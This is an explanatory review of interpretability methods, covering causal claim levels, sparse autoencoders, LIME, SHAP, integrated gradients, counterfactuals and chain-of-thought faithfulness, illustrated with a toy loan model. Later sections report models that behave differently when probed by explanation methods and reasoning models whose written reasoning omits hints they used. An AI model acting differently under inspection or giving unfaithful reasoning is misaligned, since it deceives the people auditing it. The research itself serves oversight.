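*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of claim about a latent variable, following computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. The first is that the variable correlates with an output, the second is that changing the variable changes the output, and the third is that changing the variable would have changed one particular output. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next.

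Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. Let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let v be the activations of some layer. If p(y | v) differs from p(y), the activations help predict refusal. Researchers can then say that they can decode refusal from the layer, but not yet that the layer computes it, since something earlier in the network might influence both the layer and the refusal.

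To support the second kind of claim, researchers replace the activations with chosen values v′ and compare p(y | do(v := v′)) with p(y), where "do" marks an intervention. If the model now refuses more often, they can conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the same intervention would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

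The third kind of claim is about a single case. Suppose a jailbreak has succeeded, and researchers want to know what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. A correct answer applies to that one run of the model. To extend it to other prompts, they would need an account of how the model's variables depend on one another.

The loan model illustrates the difference between the second and third levels. Setting h to 0.5 for both applicants raises the approval rate from 50% to 100%, which is a second-level claim. The third-level claim is that this change would have reversed B's decision but not A's, because the model approved A anyway. Anyone can check this by redoing the sum. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims much harder to establish for language models, partly because researchers have to specify what else stays fixed when they change an activation.

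Researchers often word their claims too strongly for their evidence. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models. Readers could take about half of them as a stronger kind of claim than the method supported. For example, a paper might say that a component "encodes" a concept when the experiment showed only that changing the component changes the output. The estimate is rough because it depends on how readers interpret everyday verbs, and many researchers may have intended the weaker meaning.

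### When several explanations fit

Even evidence at the right level may not single out one explanation. If it does, the explanation is identifiable. Joshi and colleagues explain why good reconstruction isn't enough to make a sparse autoencoder's features identifiable. If you mix any autoencoder's latent variables reversibly and let the decoder undo the mixing, the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. But where one latent variable stood for speech and another for music, each may now be a blend of both. The sparsity penalty rules out many such blends, but different sparse solutions can still have similar losses.

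*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made from known directions. The researchers packed 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common ones, so a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct activations well overall and still miss a rare concept.

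More varied data can help separate concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of examples that differ in some of their concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it cannot separate them. Similarly, the analyst of the loan model couldn't correct the label "debt strain" without comparing applicants who differ in region but not in debt or income.

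The results of interventions can also fit several explanations, because networks often have backup routes to the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers switch off either unit, the other still produces the right output. These results fit "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" equally well. A preference for simple explanations can't decide between them, because the two units are interchangeable.

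When X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, so neither is irrelevant. This further intervention is an obvious one to try in a network this small, but researchers studying a large one may not know that a backup route exists.

### What methods find in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. A neural network with random weights can provide a similar check on explanation methods. It has learned nothing, so if a method finds a convincing explanation in it, finding one like it in a trained network isn't good evidence of learning.

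In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the gap between them was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

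A likely reason is that language already has a sparse structure, since any given word is absent from most texts, and random layers preserve much of it. Features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as would be expected if they represented more abstract concepts. Training therefore changes the features, but the usual score doesn't reflect this. The same caution applies to the high scores in *Sparse Transformer*, although its comparison with an ordinary model of equal width suggests that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe.

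Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they gave each feature a random direction and let training change it only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to the original at 0.8 or above. On Gemma-2-2B, this version did almost as well as a normal sparse autoencoder. It scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal one, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when single features were used to detect concepts. It did as well as the normal one (0.73 compared with 0.72) when the researchers edited features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

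These results are less damning than they look, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. A feature that starts at right angles to a concept can end up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, so the nearly random features could still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, and the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a normal autoencoder. Even so, completely random directions did surprisingly well, so a respectable score on these tests is weak evidence for any particular feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

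### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such results as a statistical problem. An explanation is an estimate from limited data, so researchers should report its uncertainty and compare it with what they would have found if the network had learned nothing. They should also specify which questions the explanation is supposed to answer, which explanations they are prepared to consider, and how they measure error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

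L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))],

where q(C) is the true answer to a question q about the network C, S_e(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation, and D measures the difference between them. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest average error, perhaps ignoring harmless differences such as the order of the features. If several candidates tie, researchers should report all of them.

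For the comparison with random networks, the paper proposes a simple test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the vectors that represent individual words, and random layers preserve it. Doing better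 than guessing therefore doesn't show that the network computed the information, because it may already have been in the input.

Some findings hold up when the trained model is compared with versions whose layers are random. In one experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the vectors that represent the words, and about 38% after the words had passed through random layers. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random versions, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the word vectors contained.

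The paper acknowledges that passing the random-network test is only weak evidence for an explanation. Comparison with a random network can expose a false discovery, but it can't show whether A or B is responsible.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A method might be useful even if its features aren't the network's true concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts per task in two Gemma models. The detection score was the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model judged whether the output was fluent, followed the user's instruction and included the concept, giving a combined score from 0 to 2.

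| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, was the best way to steer. The sparse autoencoders did badly at steering, and also at detection unless the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature. Choosing features this way raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many of the feature descriptions were poor. Wu and colleagues agree that the descriptions were partly to blame. The probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. This fits Joshi and colleagues'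 warning that a direction can predict a concept without being one the model uses to produce it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied detection on 113 datasets. They expected sparse autoencoders to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of standard methods and then from a set that also included probes on sparse autoencoder features. Adding these probes did not meaningfully improve average performance, even in the difficult conditions, and slightly reduced it when data were plentiful and balanced.

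Sparse autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank when the standard methods were improved. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder probes use every token in a text instead of only the last, these probes beat the standard methods on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the standard methods also had a good way to use every token.

They also found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99) but scored only 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the data it was based on, much as "debt strain" is accurate for applicants from outside the region.

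Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders by relying on poor labels. They instead matched features to the topic tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA result on several of the sites, though it still trailed prompting. Their procedure also selected features for their likely effect on the output, but leaving out this step made only a modest difference, so matching features to good labels was apparently enough to find ones that influence the output.

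The comparison isn't quite even, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches for each site, whereas Wu and colleagues took a sample from an existing list of feature descriptions. It shows that some features work well for steering a model's behaviour, but not that a typical feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it more for research than for practical use.

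### Discovery and usefulness

According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in response to the negative results. Peng and colleagues think such pessimism goes too far. Detection and steering both start from an already specified concept, and there are many other ways to work with a known concept. A sparse autoencoder is also unlikely to beat a probe at detection, because its reconstruction can't contain information that the original activations lack.

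Some researchers argue that sparse autoencoders are useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. A researcher might want to know what makes people click on a headline, or which concepts are active in a language model after it writes the first line of a poem. A probe can't help until someone suggests a concept to test. A sparse autoencoder provides a long list of candidates, and auditors have used such lists to search for faults that developers had planted in a model.

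Kantamneni and colleagues' own experience partly supports this argument. In a dataset of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, they noticed a feature that often didn't match the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a feature that responded to punctuation led them to discover that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They noticed both problems first with the sparse autoencoder, although they later found that ordinary logistic regression could also reveal them.

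Some researchers would judge all explanations of latent variables by their usefulness. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Nanda and others, who proposed in 2025 that researchers choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and measure progress by results on those tasks. This approach avoids arguments about whether a feature is real, and it would have exposed the weaknesses of automated interpretability scores much sooner.

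Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if the test rules out explanations that would work on it but fail elsewhere. The label "debt strain" would be useful to a lender whose applicants all lived outside the region, because it would predict h for every one of them. No test on those applicants could reveal that the label was wrong, and it would start to mislead the lender only when somebody from the region applied.

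This objection matters less for discovery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. In that setting, a wrong label on a feature does little harm if someone tests it on new data before relying on it. A lender who wants to tell B why the model refused the loan needs the label to be right, and should check what went into h before calling it debt strain.

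## What do you learn from explaining a single prediction?

B can get an explanation of the refusal without anyone inspecting the weights or h. Most methods for explaining single predictions run the model on other inputs and compare the outputs. Some produce a feature attribution, which scores each input feature for its contribution to the prediction. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which is a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Either way, someone has to choose the other inputs, and a different choice can give a different explanation of the same prediction.

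### LIME

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") imitates a model in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain the output of a model f for an input x, LIME follows these steps:

1. Make many altered copies of x, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of a picture.
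2. Run f on each copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures its distance from x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a simple model g, usually a linear one with few features, that minimises Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the explanation. For the loan model, the copies would be applicants with slightly different numbers. B's h stays above zero after any small change to income or debt, or when the region flag is switched off. The score near B is therefore exactly 1 + i − d − r, and LIME gives income a coefficient of 1 and debt and region coefficients of −1. Small changes to A leave the score at 1, so all of A's coefficients are zero. With a larger σ, some of A's copies would have h above zero and the coefficients would no longer be zero, but the method doesn't determine which σ is right.

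Explaining a single prediction can expose a serious fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test data. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

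Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where LIME fails. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour covers the whole image. If a model is highly nonlinear even close to x, no linear g will fit it well, but the user can measure how bad the fit is.

### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants in 1953. To apply it to a prediction, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are "present". With M features in total, the Shapley value of feature j is

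φ_j = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that don't contain j.

This is the same as adding the features one at a time in every possible order, recording how much the output changes when j is added, and averaging. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built a popular family of methods called SHAP on this formula. They showed that, among explanations that add up a score for each feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

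These properties determine a unique answer only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. The simplest choice is to give absent features the values of a reference applicant. Suppose the reference has i = 2, d = 2 and r = 0, which gives a score of 1. B has the same income, 0.5 more debt and the region flag. In either order, adding the flag lowers the score by 1 and adding the debt lowers it by 0.5, so region gets −1, debt −0.5 and income 0.

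Another reference applicant, with i = 3, d = 2 and r = 0, also scores 1. This applicant differs from B in all three inputs, and the order of the changes matters because the first change never brings h above zero.

| Order of changes | Income | Debt | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, region | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| income, region, debt | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| debt, income, region | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
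| debt, region, income | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| region, income, debt | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| region, debt, income | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average | −0.58 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

The prediction and the total of −1.5 (apart from rounding) are the same as before, but the contrast has changed. The first set of scores explains why B did worse than somebody with the same income, and the second explains why B did worse than somebody who earns more. If the reference applicant also lives in the region, with i = 3, d = 2 and r = 1, income gets −1, debt gets −0.5 and region gets 0. A Shapley value for region therefore means little unless the reference is stated.

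SHAP usually averages over many reference cases, called the background data. An exact calculation needs v(S) for every combination of features. The loan model has only eight combinations, but a model with 30 features has more than a billion, so software estimates the values from samples.

### Integrated gradients

One way to explain a neural network's prediction for x is to use the gradient at x, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. The gradient is zero wherever the output is flat. For A it is zero for every input, which wrongly suggests that neither income nor debt affected the approval.

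Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in each input:

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With B as the baseline, A's income gets 0.6 and A's debt gets 0.9, which add up to the difference of 1.5 between the model's outputs for A and B.

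The explanation of B's refusal uses the same baseline, i = 3, d = 2, r = 0. Along the line from the baseline to B, d − i + r rises from −1 to 1.5 and is above zero for the last 60% of the way. Only that part contributes to the scores, so income and region get −0.6 each and debt gets −0.3. These scores are close to the Shapley values but not equal.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ much more. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable requirements, but other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic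 Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives other sets of requirements that do identify the method uniquely.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of B's refusal could be "If your income had been 2.5, the model would have approved the loan." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such statements because they are easy to understand and don't require a company to reveal how its model works. To find one, a program looks for an input x′ that is close to x but has the desired output y′, by solving

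min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs. In practice, the program keeps increasing λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The result depends on how the program measures distance. B needs d − i + r to fall by 0.5. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, raising income by 0.5 and lowering debt by 0.5 are equally good answers. If it is the sum of the squared changes, several small changes give a shorter distance than one large one. The program would then raise income by 1/6, lower debt by 1/6 and set the region flag to 5/6, which is meaningless because the flag can only be 0 or 1.

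Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With squared distances, the program proposed values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the only valid ones were 0 and 1. They then forced race to be 0 or 1 and used a different distance,

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it varies in the data. This distance favours changes to few features. For three of the five students in their example, only the exam score changed. The other two were black, and their counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race.

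One counterfactual is a narrow explanation. "If your income had been 2.5" is true of B, but it leaves out that a change of region would also have reversed the decision. Partly for this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Freiesleben and König think counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for understanding a model, though they can serve the separate aims of helping people contest a decision or find out what to change.

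### Methods that disagree

The following scores all explain the same refusal. In the LIME-style regression, each feature takes either B's value or the reference applicant's, and all eight combinations have equal weight.

| Method and reference | Income | Debt | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, i = 3, d = 2, r = 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, same reference | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
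| LIME-style regression, same reference | −0.625 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
| Integrated gradients, all inputs zero | +2 | −2.5 | −1 |

The regression's scores add up to −1.625 instead of −1.5. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME can go wrong in this way and worked out the weights that make the regression yield exact Shapley values. But the biggest disagreement in the table comes from the choice of reference. B's income counts against the application when compared with somebody who earns 3, but in its favour when compared with somebody who has no income and no debt.

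In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such conflicts occur. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They also compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Agreement was worse on text. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP largely agreed about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. When asked how they resolve disagreements, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know in 86% of their answers.

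Much of this disagreement is harmless if the methods answer different questions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct. They want researchers to report the assumptions behind each one, including the reference and what it means for a feature to be absent. Reporting the references would resolve the conflicts in the table above, because readers would then expect the scores to differ.

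It wouldn't help when a single method gives different explanations of the same prediction. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same person, changing only the random sample of 100 background cases. For one neural network trained on credit data, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the most important feature hardly ever changed. When several features have similar scores, as B's income and region do, a small sampling error can change their order. Explanations were also unstable for some predictions that the model made with high confidence.

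A stable explanation isn't necessarily right. Hwang and colleagues also summarised the background data with a few typical cases, which gave much more consistent results. But the summary is a different reference, and the top features often differed from those found with the full data. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary.

Retraining can change the ranking too. If two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete across equally good models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests scoring groups of features instead of individual features, and proves that this can succeed on some simple functions where scores for single features must fail.

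### Manipulation

Someone who controls the model or the explanation can exploit these weaknesses. The lender could always choose reference applicants from B's region, which would give region a score of zero for everyone who lives there. Each score would be correct, but nobody would see that the model uses region.

A dishonest developer can also build a model that behaves well only while it is being explained. LIME and SHAP test models on artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble real cases. A lender's program could detect these unrealistic inputs and ignore region when processing them, but still use region for real applicants. Krishna and colleagues cite Slack and others, who showed that LIME and SHAP are open to attacks. Gradient methods have a similar weakness. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers have found tiny changes to an input that barely alter the prediction but give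 a very different attribution.

Freiesleben and König reply that such attacks don't show that the methods are wrong. An explanation has to be simple, so it can describe only some aspects of a model, but it may describe those correctly. They add that a developer might fool SHAP or LIME but couldn't fool every method all the time. This is a good defence of the mathematics and a reason for an auditor to use several methods. It is less reassuring for applicants who see only the one explanation the lender has chosen.

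### True to the model or true to the data?

Even an accurate explanation may depend on inputs that could never occur. If, as considered earlier, everyone in the region receives a housing allowance of 1 and the lender records it as income, then switching off B's region flag while leaving income at 2 creates an applicant who gets the allowance without living there. If B moved away, the flag would switch off but recorded income would also fall to 1, so h would still be 1.5 and the model would still refuse the loan, even though the flag affected its calculation.

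For Shapley values, the dispute is over how to fill in absent features. One option is to draw their values from the background data regardless of the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The other is to draw them only from cases that match the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

People call the first version "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the second version but suggested treating features as independent to simplify the calculation, which turns it into the first. The two agree if the features really are independent.

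Suppose the lender also records a postcode group that always equals the region flag, and the model ignores it. The first formula gives the postcode group a score of zero, while the second gives it the same score as region, because knowing either one reveals the other. Someone checking which inputs the model uses needs the first formula. The second could help someone looking for information that might stand in for region, but it would mislead anyone who assumed that the model uses every input with a nonzero score.

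Freiesleben and König accept that unrealistic inputs can be useful for debugging and for testing a model's robustness. They object to them for most other purposes because models extrapolate badly, and equally accurate models can disagree widely on cases unlike their training data. But staying close to real data requires estimating which combinations of feature values are realistic, and that estimate can be wrong.

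Unrealistic inputs also make explanations hard to check. A common test deletes the features that an explanation calls important and measures how far the prediction falls. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this on a model that finds security flaws in computer code. For one piece of code, deleting the most important 20% of the words, according to either of two gradient methods, lowered the model's score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. The random deletion probably did more damage because it left code unlike anything in the training data, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of which words mattered. The researchers designed other tests, including some in which they plant a trigger in the model so that they know what an explanation should find.

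### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Even exact scores on realistic inputs may not tell people what they want to know. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem concerns someone who sees a feature's score and tries to infer how the model would behave if that feature changed. It makes two assumptions:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Linear means that if one model is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
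2. The class of possible models is moderately rich. It has to include models that behave differently near the input but make up for the difference elsewhere, so that the score stays the same. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, inferring the model's behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing.

A person who sees only an input's attribution score cannot know whether raising that input slightly would increase or decrease the output. Suppose two models each take one input, x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. The first outputs x. The second outputs 3x up to x = 1 and 4 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of +2 in both. But raising x slightly above 2 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

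SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey aren't quite right to summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But satisfying these two requirements doesn't make the scores informative about the model's behaviour near the input.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. If its score for a feature is +2 and the feature is 2 above its baseline, then its weight is 1 for every input. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients when the question is about a small enough change, because they measure the slope at the input directly. In the example, the two models have gradients of 1 and −1 at x = 2, so their gradients distinguish them. LIME isn't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but that doesn't guarantee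 that LIME does better.

The simplest way to find out whether B would get the loan with a debt of 2 is to run the model again with that debt. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once someone has specified the question, repeated runs like this can answer it better than more complicated attribution methods. The theorem is a strong reason not to use attributions to predict what a change would do, but it doesn't affect their use in explaining how one prediction differs from a stated reference.

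### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people often read it as an explanation of how the model reached that answer. Like a LIME explanation, it concerns a single prediction, but the model generates it. The reasons in the text may not be the ones that determined the answer.

Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess B, and the model writes that B's debt is too high. The lender can resubmit the application with a lower debt and see whether the answer changes as the stated reason implies. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a similar test, which changes the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning. The lender should also change the region flag, because if that reverses the answer, the written reasoning left out something important.

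Other tests change or remove the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four that Lanham and others developed: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite the mistakes or the filler, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning. But a model that depends on its written reasoning could still be influenced by something it never mentions.

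Researchers often look for such omissions by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer, and checking whether the stated reasoning of a model that used the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Chen and others from 2025, in which reasoning models mentioned a hint in only 1–20% of the cases where they had used it. It also cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than size did.

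These percentages are hard to compare because they depend partly on the test. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that results are sensitive to the classifier that judges whether reasoning is faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) found three reasoning models much more faithful than non-reasoning models, but tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. A model's score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how faithful its reasoning is on a different task.

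Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which reinforcement learning rewarded models only for correct answers. Faithfulness fell by 10–14 percentage points, while accuracy did not drop much. This is unsurprising because a model that gives false reasons for a correct answer gets the same reward as one that gives the true reasons. Other research cited there found that a model's answer may be fixed before it writes the reasoning, and that damaging a step stops affecting the answer once the reasoning is about 70–85% complete.

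Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it isn't entirely faithful. It should be most informative when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without one. When a model answers without any visible reasoning, people have to explain the answer by varying the prompt and watching the output, or by examining the model's latent variables.

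## When can one target stand in for another, and how does the task decide?

Explaining one target sometimes also answers a question about another. The loan model's parameters and B's application determine B's h and score, so anyone who has the parameters and the application can work out why the model refused B. But no number of explained predictions can determine the parameters, because a model with rescaled weights can give every applicant the same score as the original. In a model with billions of parameters, even knowing the parameters is little help in explaining a prediction, since working out the prediction from them just means running the model.

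People more often want to use single predictions to understand the behaviour of the whole model. The obvious approach is to explain many predictions and combine the results, but how they are combined matters a great deal.

### Averaging explanations

Suppose an auditor explains ten decisions, nine for applicants like A and one for B. Switching off the region flag raises B's score by 1 and leaves the other nine unchanged, so the average change is 0.1. A model that subtracted 0.1 from the score of everybody in the region would give the same average, but it would have approved all ten applicants. The average therefore can't show that B was refused a loan because of the region flag.

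Heatmaps of pictures have the same problem. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or bow. The average heatmap highlights the centre of the picture, presumably because photographers tend to put ships there.

Other kinds of average give more or less weight to rare cases. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which describes a way to locate facts inside language models, puts the same fact to a model in m different phrasings. It combines an internal feature's scores Φ(p) for the separate phrasings with a power mean:

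M = ((1/m) Σ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ to 1/2 rewards features that recur across phrasings, and setting it to 2 rewards features that respond strongly to any one phrasing. Applied to the ten loan decisions, the formula gives these results:

| Changes in score | ρ = 1/2 | ρ = 1 (ordinary average) | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 0 and one of 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Ten of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

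The right choice depends on what the researcher is looking for. Someone who wants to know where a model stores a fact can reasonably discount an effect that appears in one phrasing out of ten, but an auditor looking for discrimination can't. *Circuit-Diff* discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. That makes sense for rewordings of one fact, but it would be a mistake when comparing loan applicants, because a feature that helps some people and harms others may be what the auditor needs to find.

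### Clustering explanations

Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped explanations instead of averaging them. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), produced the four groups of "horse" heatmaps described earlier. It works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for each picture with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until every pixel has a share.
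2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, for example with exp(−‖m_i − m_j‖²/2σ²), where m_i and m_j are the two heatmaps.
3. Treat the heatmaps as points in a network with stronger links between more similar ones, and use the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes this network to place similar heatmaps close together.
4. Divide the points into groups, and have a person look at what the heatmaps in each group highlight.

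The copyright tag that two of the groups relied on appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag off horse pictures, the model's confidence in its answer dropped sharply, and when they pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". This kind of shortcut is called a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues.

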